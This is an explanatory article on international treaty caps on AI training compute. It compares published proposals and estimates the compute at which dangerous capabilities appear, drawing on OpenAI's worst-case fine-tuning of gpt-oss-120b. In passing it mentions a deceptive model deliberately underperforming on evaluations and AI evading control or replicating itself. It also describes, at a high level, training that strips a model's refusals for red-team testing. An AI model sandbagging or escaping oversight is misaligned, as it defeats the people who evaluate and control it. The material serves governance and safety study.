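# Which dangerous capability an international limit on AI training compute should be set to prevent

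## Training compute, caps and dangerous capabilities

A compute cap forbids developers to train AI models with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have proposed that states agree on one by treaty, because they fear that more capable AI systems will help people build weapons or will escape human control. The right level depends on which capability the cap is meant to prevent. Preventing AI that gives useful help with developing a pathogen would probably require a much lower cap than preventing AI that outperforms every human expert.

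### What a training run is

AI models such as the language models behind chatbots consist of very large sets of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets the parameters' values. In the main stage, pretraining, a program has the model guess the next word in a stretch of text, compares the guess with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to improve the guess. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

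Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second and so completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Developers therefore use many chips at once. A hundred thousand of the newer H100s, at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second each, could complete 10^26 FLOP in twelve days at full speed, and ten thousand would take about four months. A limit on training compute covers both cases because the total is the same.

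Each step in the exponent multiplies the computation and its cost by ten. Assuming a rather optimistic rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100, Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of the final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. Companies have already trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and estimates the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not always disclose the exact figure or even track it, so larger runs may well exist.

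### Why limit compute and not the capability itself

A limit on training compute can apply before a training run begins, whereas a direct ban on a dangerous capability can take effect only once the capability exists, in a file that people can copy or steal. Developers can calculate a run's compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and the cost of the run gives them every reason to. They cannot calculate capabilities in the same way, because forecasts of what a model will be able to do differ widely and testers need at least a partly trained model. Even then, Heim and Koessler note, a small change in the wording of a test question can change the result a great deal, testers struggle to prove that an ability is absent, and a company, or a deceptive model, may underperform on purpose.

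Compute could serve this purpose only because capability has risen with it. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between pretraining compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. More compute gives a lower loss, and models with a lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. A developer who keeps the same methods and trains with less compute should expect a weaker model, which makes compute harder to game than a benchmark score.

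Unlike benchmarks, compute also depends on physical equipment. Large runs need large numbers of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can in principle find, withhold and count them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats the common description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A cloud provider could confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. These advantages are still mostly potential. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on figures that developers report, and none has an independent technical way to check them. Self-reporting may be enough for companies that face their own government's inspectors, but rival states would be unlikely to accept it from one another.

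The case against compute thresholds begins with the loose correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. Loss falls smoothly, while a particular skill may seem to arrive all at once, and on some tasks larger models have done worse before improving again. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society defends itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

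Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more pretraining compute would. They report that it usually uses around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that the highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding a small robotics model. They concluded in 2024 that regulators should count only pretraining compute and allow for post-training with a safety margin of about a factor of ten. That advice holds only as long as post-training uses little compute relative to pretraining.

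Developers can also make a model more capable after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes gains from long reasoning and repeated attempts when the model is used, from software that turns it into an agent with tools and memory, and from compression that fits strong abilities onto ordinary hardware. In Ansari's illustrative figures, which are not measurements, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful first screen. Some large training runs also seem to have added little capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, pretrained on more data than any earlier model, did not strike assessors as markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that its rivals had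 better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Comparisons across companies are therefore much weaker evidence for a fixed compute threshold than comparisons between runs that use the same training recipe.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible duties, and that regulators should base burdensome, definitive ones on better measures, such as tests of what the finished model can do. They want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, then decide what to do based on the results. This argument supports reporting thresholds, amounts of compute above which a developer must notify, test or publish, but it does not extend to a cap, which bases the most drastic requirement on the crude measure.

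The compute rules now in force are reporting requirements. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision, shows that the 2026 amendments kept this threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, and may argue in the same notice that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

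Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to the market, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A provider that meets its obligations may still train a model with 10^27 FLOP.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice (full text in the AI law database AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The EU also counts both, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) adds that the recitals of the EU's AI Act extend the count to the generation of synthetic training data. Developers above the Californian threshold must publish a report when they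 release a model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Here too the law lets the developer decide how large the run is. A 2023 US executive order used the same threshold for federal reporting until the government revoked it. Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds than either the Californian or the EU law.

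A fixed threshold catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Experts and EU governments have pressed the Commission to update the EU threshold, but it had not committed to doing so as of April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). A study for the Commission's science service by Erben, Negele and colleagues, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), proposes regular reviews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that they recommended raising the threshold to 10^26.

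An outdated reporting threshold mainly wastes effort, because officials read notices about models that no longer worry anyone. Regulators can fix this by raising the threshold, and they have reason to do so as better training methods put strong models within reach of small firms. A cap meant to keep a capability from existing must instead be lowered as methods improve, however many developers that affects. Errors also do more harm under a cap. A firm that crosses a reporting threshold with a harmless model can test it and be excused, but a cap prevents the model from being trained, so nobody learns that it was harmless. Supporters of a cap have to argue that, for some capability, this loss is justified because a warning after training would come too late.

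### The target, the warning line and the number

Arguments about caps often go wrong because people use one figure for three things. The target capability is the ability the cap is meant to prevent. A warning line is an earlier, less dangerous ability that suggests the target is near. The compute figure is a proxy for one of these abilities, used because officials can check it in advance. For instance, one person might propose a cap of some number of FLOP to prevent superintelligence, with AI that can do most AI research as the warning line. Another might propose the same cap to stop AI from helping with nerve agents. They would support the same treaty text for different reasons, and new evidence could lead them to disagree about the cap.

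Existing laws can tie a compute figure only loosely to a capability. California's law is concerned with any single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The law uses the 10^26 figure only to select the companies that must consider such incidents, and nothing in it implies that these abilities appear at 10^26.

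The European definition is even looser. Under it, "high impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it specifies no particular ability, and the models it covers change as the frontier advances. That is workable for a reporting rule but not for a cap, because being among the most advanced models doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. The same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also includes a proposal to identify such models directly by reducing their scores on a range of benchmarks to a few numbers. This would measure capabilities instead of using training compute as a proxy, but only for models that developers have already trained.

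Confusing the target capability with the warning capability leads to a cap at the wrong level. Suppose testers find the warning capability in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The target capability may need ten times as much compute, a thousand times as much, or only a better way of using the same model. A cap at 10^26 FLOP might therefore forbid much harmless work, while a cap well above that would rest on a guess about how much more compute the target needs.

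### Five candidates and four questions

Five capabilities are repeatedly proposed as the target. Help with biological and chemical weapons means that a model enables people to make or release such weapons when they could not have done so with other tools. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in through them. Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new machines, obtain money and computing power, and keep running without human help. Automated AI research means that AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, which could start a loop of AI building better AI. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

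On this list, the things bad people might do with AI overlap with the things AI might do by itself. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment that Scholefield and colleagues draw on, includes offensive cyber skills among the abilities associated with loss of control, alongside autonomous replication and AI development.

Four questions decide whether any of these five is a good target.

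1. How great is the harm? A cap takes away everything a larger model could have done, including the medicine and the science, so the danger has to outweigh all of that and not just the bad uses.
2. Does the capability depend on the size of the training run? It may not. Heim and Koessler point out that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, need about a hundred times less compute than general models and depend more on the quality of their data. A cap high enough to permit ordinary chatbots would miss them.
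3. Has the capability already appeared? A cap can prevent only what does not yet exist. If models below the line already have the ability, the cap may still hold back stronger versions of it, but that is a different aim and needs its own argument.
4. Would a cheaper measure do? If tests before release, controls on who may use a model, or better protection against theft would reduce the danger enough, states have little reason to forbid the training itself.

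## What published proposals aim to prevent and where they set the limit

Most treaty proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, but the training compute limits in four drafts or plans published since 2023 range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the rental prices quoted earlier, a training run at the lowest limit would cost under $1 million, and one at the highest would cost about $700 million. Grok 4's training compute falls between the two limits.

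### Bans below existing models

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a full treaty with two compute thresholds. States would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", and regulate those above 10^21 FLOP, the "Danger Threshold". Developers working between the two would have to show safeguards such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The ban extends to deployment, possession and use, civilian or military, and the article that imposes it has no exception for existing models. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year.

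Miotti's proposed treaty covers a broad set of dangers. A clause separate from the compute limit prohibits human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI regardless of the compute used, and the preamble mentions both uncontrolled systems and human misuse. Miotti calls the compute thresholds "imperfect proxies" and expects states to lower them over time, but gives almost no argument for the number and does not explain why the ban starts at 10^24 rather than ten times higher or lower.

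In their comparison of proposed thresholds, Scholefield and colleagues give this treaty's figure as 10^21, but that is the level for regulation, not for the ban. They separately list 10^24 as the level above which only a proposed multinational consortium called MAGIC could build models. That arrangement comes from *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, which proposes that the United States and the United Kingdom adopt national caps first and then seek a global one.

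Two years later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, chose the same ban level. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, because they expect such systems to produce superintelligence within months or a few years. An earlier draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also opens with a ban on developing superintelligence "by any means". Both texts ban superintelligence itself and use compute rules to enforce the ban.

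Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring advance approval and monitoring from 10^22. They set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* extends to older models. People could keep using a model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the agreement, but could post-train it with no more than 10^23 FLOP. The proposed agreement also leaves room for exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

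MIRI set its ban at 10^24 FLOP, a cautious level, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It calls the choice a gamble that this much compute is not enough to train either one with the methods available when the agreement starts. The limit is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two freely downloadable models from 2025, and far below the frontier. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models were already above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

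### Bans above existing models

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent the same thing with a limit a thousand times higher. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a ban on using more than 10^27 FLOP in total and on running any AI system faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full output of 100,000 H100s. The cap on total compute is meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and the speed limit to keep it from operating too quickly. Companies would have to report compute at or above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second.

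Aguirre's 10^27 limit is stricter than it looks because it counts all the computation that contributes to a model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning, producing the answer, and the full total for any larger model whose outputs were used in training. It excludes models that developers trained and then discarded. Most public estimates count only the final training run, so they give lower figures than Aguirre's method would.

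He explains in a footnote that he chose 10^27 because it was more than any system had used at the time, and that a larger or smaller figure might prove right as people learn how capability scales. The cap is one part of his plan and is meant to prevent only a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, "unless it is quite low", is unlikely to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI) capable of serious disruption. By AGI he means AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would control AGI through strict legal liability for developers and licences that depend on proof of safety. To keep AI from helping people make weapons, he would mainly restrict access to powerful models and their public release.

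*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, has a similar aim, which is to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce such agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the plan's April 2025 edition sets a ban above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP per second and requires licences from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP per second. They report that it also requires a licence for changes that increase a model's capability, with no fixed compute threshold. They give no reasons for the figures. Aguirre endorses the plan but describes it as more centralised than his own, because all frontier development would pass through a single international body, and he expects it to need more political will.

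### Proposals that leave the number open

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their supply that could halt large training runs. It aims to prevent "uncontrollably powerful AI", and the harms it lists range from disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons to the permanent loss of human control. Koopmanschap and Barten record this proposal as a ban at 10^25 FLOP. The original instead describes 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling often cited in regulatory proposals, above which a developer faces closer scrutiny, alongside 10^20 FLOP per second for clusters. It leaves the permitted amount of compute to an international or multilateral governance body.

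They do say how that body could revise the number. Testers would run a broad set of capability evaluations, and when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, the body would lower the limit to match. They reject evaluations as the main trigger, since tests can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, but accept them for calibration if regulators add a wide safety margin. This method could keep a limit at the same level of capability over time, but it doesn't determine which level to start from.

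Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with no automatic ban. National AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and audit every model above it during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use, states would have to make the developer pause. The treaty can cover several dangers at once because auditors examine the model itself. The disadvantage is that, unlike a cap, it would not act before training begins.

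Their review lists other figures, which trigger different rules. A 2023 treaty draft by Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest starting regulation at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25. A framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues does not use compute at all and refers instead to "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk.

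| Proposal | What it aims to prevent | Ban on training | Lower level | Limit on speed or cluster size | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous AI | Above 10^24 FLOP | 10^21: regulation and safeguards | None | Compute as a proxy for capability; no argument for this level |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 (MIRI) | Superintelligence | Above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | 10^22: approval and monitoring | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities | Unknown danger point, so a cautious level; falling compute needs |
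| Aguirre, 2025 | Superintelligence, with AGI left mainly to liability and licensing | Above 10^27 FLOP, including all compute behind an output | 10^25: reporting | For running AI: ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, reporting from 10^18 | More than any system had used at the time |
| *A Narrow Path*, as reported by Koopmanschap and Barten | Superintelligence, for 20 years | Above 10^27 FLOP | 10^25: licence | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence from 10^17 | None reported |
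| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Uncontrollably powerful AI | Level left to a governance body; 10^25 cited as an example | None fixed | 10^20 FLOP/s cited as an example | No level chosen |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control | None; pause if audits find unacceptable risk | Audit threshold left to AI safety institutes | None | No level chosen |

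### Why similar aims produce different numbers

The choice of target accounts for some of the thousandfold gap. All four numerical bans name superintelligence as their target, but they would stop AI development at different points before it. Scher and colleagues want to halt before AI can automate AI research, and Miotti would ban human-level AI outright, whereas Aguirre relies on other rules for those stages. Stopping earlier requires a lower cap. How much lower is unknown, because none of the four bases its cap on an estimate of the compute at which any of these stages would appear. None bases it on the compute needed for weapons advice, hacking or self-copying either.

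Two people raised their proposed limits while still fearing superintelligence, which also suggests that the target is not the main reason the limits differ. Miotti set his ban at 10^24 FLOP in 2023, and the plan he published with colleagues soon afterwards reportedly sets it at 10^27. Bilge, who co-wrote that plan, had earlier proposed 2.5 × 10^25. The plan has a licensing system below the ban, which may have made a higher ban acceptable to them, and by then several companies had already trained above their old limits.

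The cap's role in each proposal probably matters more. MIRI treats it as the main barrier, backed by restrictions on research into better training methods. Aguirre treats it as a "hard backstop" behind liability, licensing and safety cases, so it only has to stop what those miss. Someone who trusted these other measures less would want a lower cap against the same danger.

Different attitudes to risk also widen the gap between the two limits. Aguirre and MIRI both admit that they don't know where the danger begins. Aguirre sets his limit just above all existing models and promises to adjust it. MIRI hopes that the danger begins somewhere above today's best models, but it sets its limit far below them because it can't tell how far above. Evidence about capabilities could narrow this disagreement, but not remove it while the estimates stay vague, because the two sides differ on whether it is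 worse to set the limit too high or too low.

A cap set just above the largest existing model has to be higher the later it is proposed. Grok 4 used half the compute that Aguirre's limit allows, and at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, the largest training runs would go from that level to the limit in about five months. A cap meant to hold capability down has to be lower the later it is proposed. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability drops about threefold a year, and it planned for its agreement to take effect one to two years after publication. On that estimate, Miotti's 2023 limit of 10^24 FLOP is stricter than MIRI's 2025 limit of the same size, which allows a model that would have needed about 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier.

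How much of the gap timing can explain depends roughly on the yearly rate assumed. Eight months separate Aguirre's essay from MIRI's draft, and adding MIRI's two-year allowance gives 32 months. At threefold a year, that accounts for a factor of about 19 and leaves more than fiftyfold unexplained. MIRI believes that the recent rate is much faster. At tenfold a year, the same 32 months would account for a factor of more than 400, nearly the whole gap. This comparison assumes that Aguirre's limit would apply at once, which is close to his plan, since it begins with the US government asking companies to stop any run above 10^27 FLOP.

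High limits are easier to enforce because the training they restrict needs large sites, which are far easier to find. A thousand H100s at full speed reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, while 10^27 would take 100,000 of them about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites begin to miss facilities at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI writes that its own 16-chip threshold probably can't be reliably monitored and that it chose not to give this much weight. Aguirre considers it an advantage of his plan that only a few large companies would face any requirements.

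The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* may make its limit on total compute stricter in practice than Aguirre's. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify whether the speed limit applies to the machines used for training. If it does, a single site running at the permitted 10^19 FLOP per second would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a developer who wanted a model sooner would have to train a smaller one. Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a finished system, so it would not slow training in this way.

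### Who could change the limit, and when

Every proposal allows the limit to change. Miotti wants states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and would let an international agency lift the moratorium if there is compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. In MIRI's draft, according to its summary, a technical body updates the thresholds, but the United States or China can veto the changes. The body's director can also impose an emergency change for up to thirty days. Aguirre would have an agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it once developers can offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

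The conditions for raising a cap depend on what the cap is meant to prevent much more directly than the starting numbers do. Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich calls them "relaxation conditions". In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that states can judge whether a condition has been met only if they agree on why they limited AI as well as on the limit. He lists rogue AI, engineered pandemics, the failure of military deterrence and unemployment as reasons that different governments might have. If one government signed because it feared pandemics and another because it feared superintelligence, better vaccines and disease surveillance might persuade the first to raise the cap but would give the second no reason to agree.

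Finke examined eight arms control and environmental regimes, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed initial period. At its start, states would found an organisation to write the conditions for relaxing the limit. Under his proposal, states could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI asks for twelve months' notice, to give the other parties time to make sure that a departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

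## Estimating the training compute at which a capability appears

None of the four numerical bans is based on an estimate of a dangerous capability's onset compute, which is the lowest training compute at which the capability appears, given the training methods of a stated date. The definition includes a date because better methods keep lowering the onset. It specifies the lowest compute because developers can use more than necessary. If one company gets a capability from a well-designed run of 10^25 FLOP and another needs 10^26, the onset is at or below 10^25.

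Measuring onset compute directly would require training a series of increasingly large models with the best methods of the day and testing each one. That would be extremely expensive at frontier scale, so researchers estimate onset compute from models that companies have already trained. They can bracket the onset between a model that fails a test and one that passes, or fit a curve to many models' scores. Both methods need models that come close to passing, so neither works for a capability that no model has approached.

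### Bracketing between a failure and a pass

Bracketing estimates the range of training compute in which a capability appears. Testers choose a test and a pass mark, run several models through it, and look up the training compute of the largest model that fails and the smallest that passes. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP fails and one trained with 10^26 passes, the capability appears between those two levels, provided that both developers used equally good methods.

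The upper end is more reliable than the lower end. When a model passes, its training compute was evidently enough, whatever mistakes its developer made. A failure is weaker evidence that the compute was insufficient, because the same amount might have been enough with better data, better post-training or more skilful testers.

Models trained with more compute also aren't always more capable. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet GPT-5 did better at tasks such as coding and search because OpenAI had concentrated on new post-training methods for a smaller model. If GPT-5 passed a coding test that GPT-4.5 failed, the bracket's lower bound would be above its upper bound. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a similar case within one product family. GPT-5-thinking-mini solved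 a simulated network attack in two of 30 unaided attempts, while the full GPT-5-thinking never did, probably because it tended to stop sooner. In such cases, an analyst should set aside the larger model's failure and use the largest failing model below the smallest passing one.

### The lower end: gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model, because it could not recall the model afterwards. The resulting paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), assumes an attacker who has technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

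The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version was trained to use a web browser, answer biology questions, and find errors that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory protocols. The hacking version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player exploits a deliberately insecure program to retrieve a hidden string.

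On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version retrained on biology beat the expert baseline. The retrained version still fell short of the median expert at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others. The version trained for hacking improved on professional-level challenges by no more than the margin of error. In the simulated networks, no model that OpenAI tested completed an attack unaided. Most failures came from running out of time, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

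OpenAI calls its danger threshold "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model was below the threshold in both domains. Three outside reviewers, the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

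This is a much better lower end for the estimate than an ordinary failed test, because the testers worked hard to make the model pass. For hacking, they also let it choose the best of several possible next steps and trained it on a stronger model's successful attempts, but gained at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues still list reasons why they may have underestimated what the model could do, including small training sets and simple supporting software. The outside review is also valuable because the verdict helped clear the way for a release that OpenAI wanted.

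OpenAI reports that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours but gives no figure in FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at that speed throughout. Large runs reach 30 to 50% of a chip's peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which reduces the total to between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10^24. If OpenAI used a lower-precision number format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast, the total doubles. The usual figure of 5 × 10^24 falls within the resulting range of roughly 2 to 8 × 10^24.

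That figure leaves out the harmful fine-tuning. At the $1.80 an hour quoted earlier, the million dollars that OpenAI imagined an attacker spending would rent about 560,000 H100-hours, a quarter of the original run. If OpenAI spent as much, the fine-tuning used at least 6 × 10^23 FLOP, several times the limit that MIRI proposes for post-training. The total would be far higher under Aguirre's counting rule, which would include all of o3's training compute because o3 produced some of the training data. The lower end of the bracket therefore depends on which compute is counted as well as on a measurement.

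### The upper end: GPT-5

Two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI announced that it would treat GPT-5's thinking version as High in biology and chemistry. The two models are good to compare because OpenAI applied the same threshold to both in the same week, using many of the same tests.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's training compute, so the best available figure is a ceiling, the compute of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists that at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make the bracket at most about 13 times wide. In its newsletter on GPT-5, however, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have used only slightly less compute than Grok 4, which it estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bracket could then be almost a hundred times wide. In either case, GPT-5 may have used much less compute than GPT-4.5.

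| OpenAI model, 2025 | Training compute | OpenAI's judgement on biology |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, retrained for harm | About 5 × 10^24 FLOP (range 2 to 8 × 10^24) | Below High |
| o3 | Undisclosed; Epoch AI suspects more than 10^25 | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | Undisclosed | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5, thinking version | Undisclosed; very likely less than GPT-4.5 | Treated as High, as a precaution |

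OpenAI's precautionary classification of GPT-5 is a bigger problem for the bracket than the missing compute figure. OpenAI writes that it has no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It attached the same caveat a few weeks earlier to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a browser and a terminal. In both cases, the company treated the model as if it had crossed the line because it could no longer rule that out. That is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't show that either model has the capability, which may first appear at a higher level of training compute.

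The test scores hardly differ between the two ends. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, ran the same automated biology tests on both models and compared them with o3. GPT-5 performed about as well as o3, scoring 41.4% against o3's 42.0% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where human experts averaged 22.6%. The retrained gpt-oss-120b was also level with o3 on average, although SecureBio found it less reliable than o3 across a wider range of tasks.

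If GPT-5 had crossed the threshold, o3 probably had too, and the retrained gpt-oss-120b was close to it. The capability would then have appeared, as of August 2025, at not far above 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If GPT-5 had not crossed it, the estimated range has no upper bound. A cap drafted that summer to exclude even doubtful cases would have had to be near 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times MIRI's limit and 1/200 of Aguirre's.

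The compute range for hacking has the same gap at its upper end. The retrained gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 both fell below OpenAI's High level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, released seven months later, in March 2026. OpenAI has not published that model's training compute. The two ends of the range also come from different dates, and training methods changed in between.

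### Compute figures that developers keep secret

For most frontier models, the compute figure in a bracket is an estimate. Epoch AI uses three methods, depending on what a developer reveals. If the model's design and data are known, it counts the operations. For language models, a common rule is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments), then by six. For a model like gpt-oss-120b, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count. OpenAI gives that number, 5.1 billion, but describes the data only as "trillions of tokens", so the compute can't be calculated this way.

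Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and a utilisation rate, as in the calculation above. If the developer discloses neither the data nor the hardware, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. Its final estimate is the median across tests.

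Epoch AI tested this last method on models whose training compute was known, by hiding the figures and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for DeepSeek-v2. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as o3, which spend extra computation while answering and so may follow a different curve. Most of the "cannot rule out" verdicts are about these models.

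Other estimates rest on several inferences. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI starts from the roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasons that a larger model must have used more, and estimates 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Its entry lists 1.5 × 10^26 and is labeled "speculative". In Epoch AI's main database, that label allows for a 31-fold error in either direction, compared with threefold for a "confident" entry. A 31-fold error at one end of the 13-fold bracket would be larger than the bracket itself.

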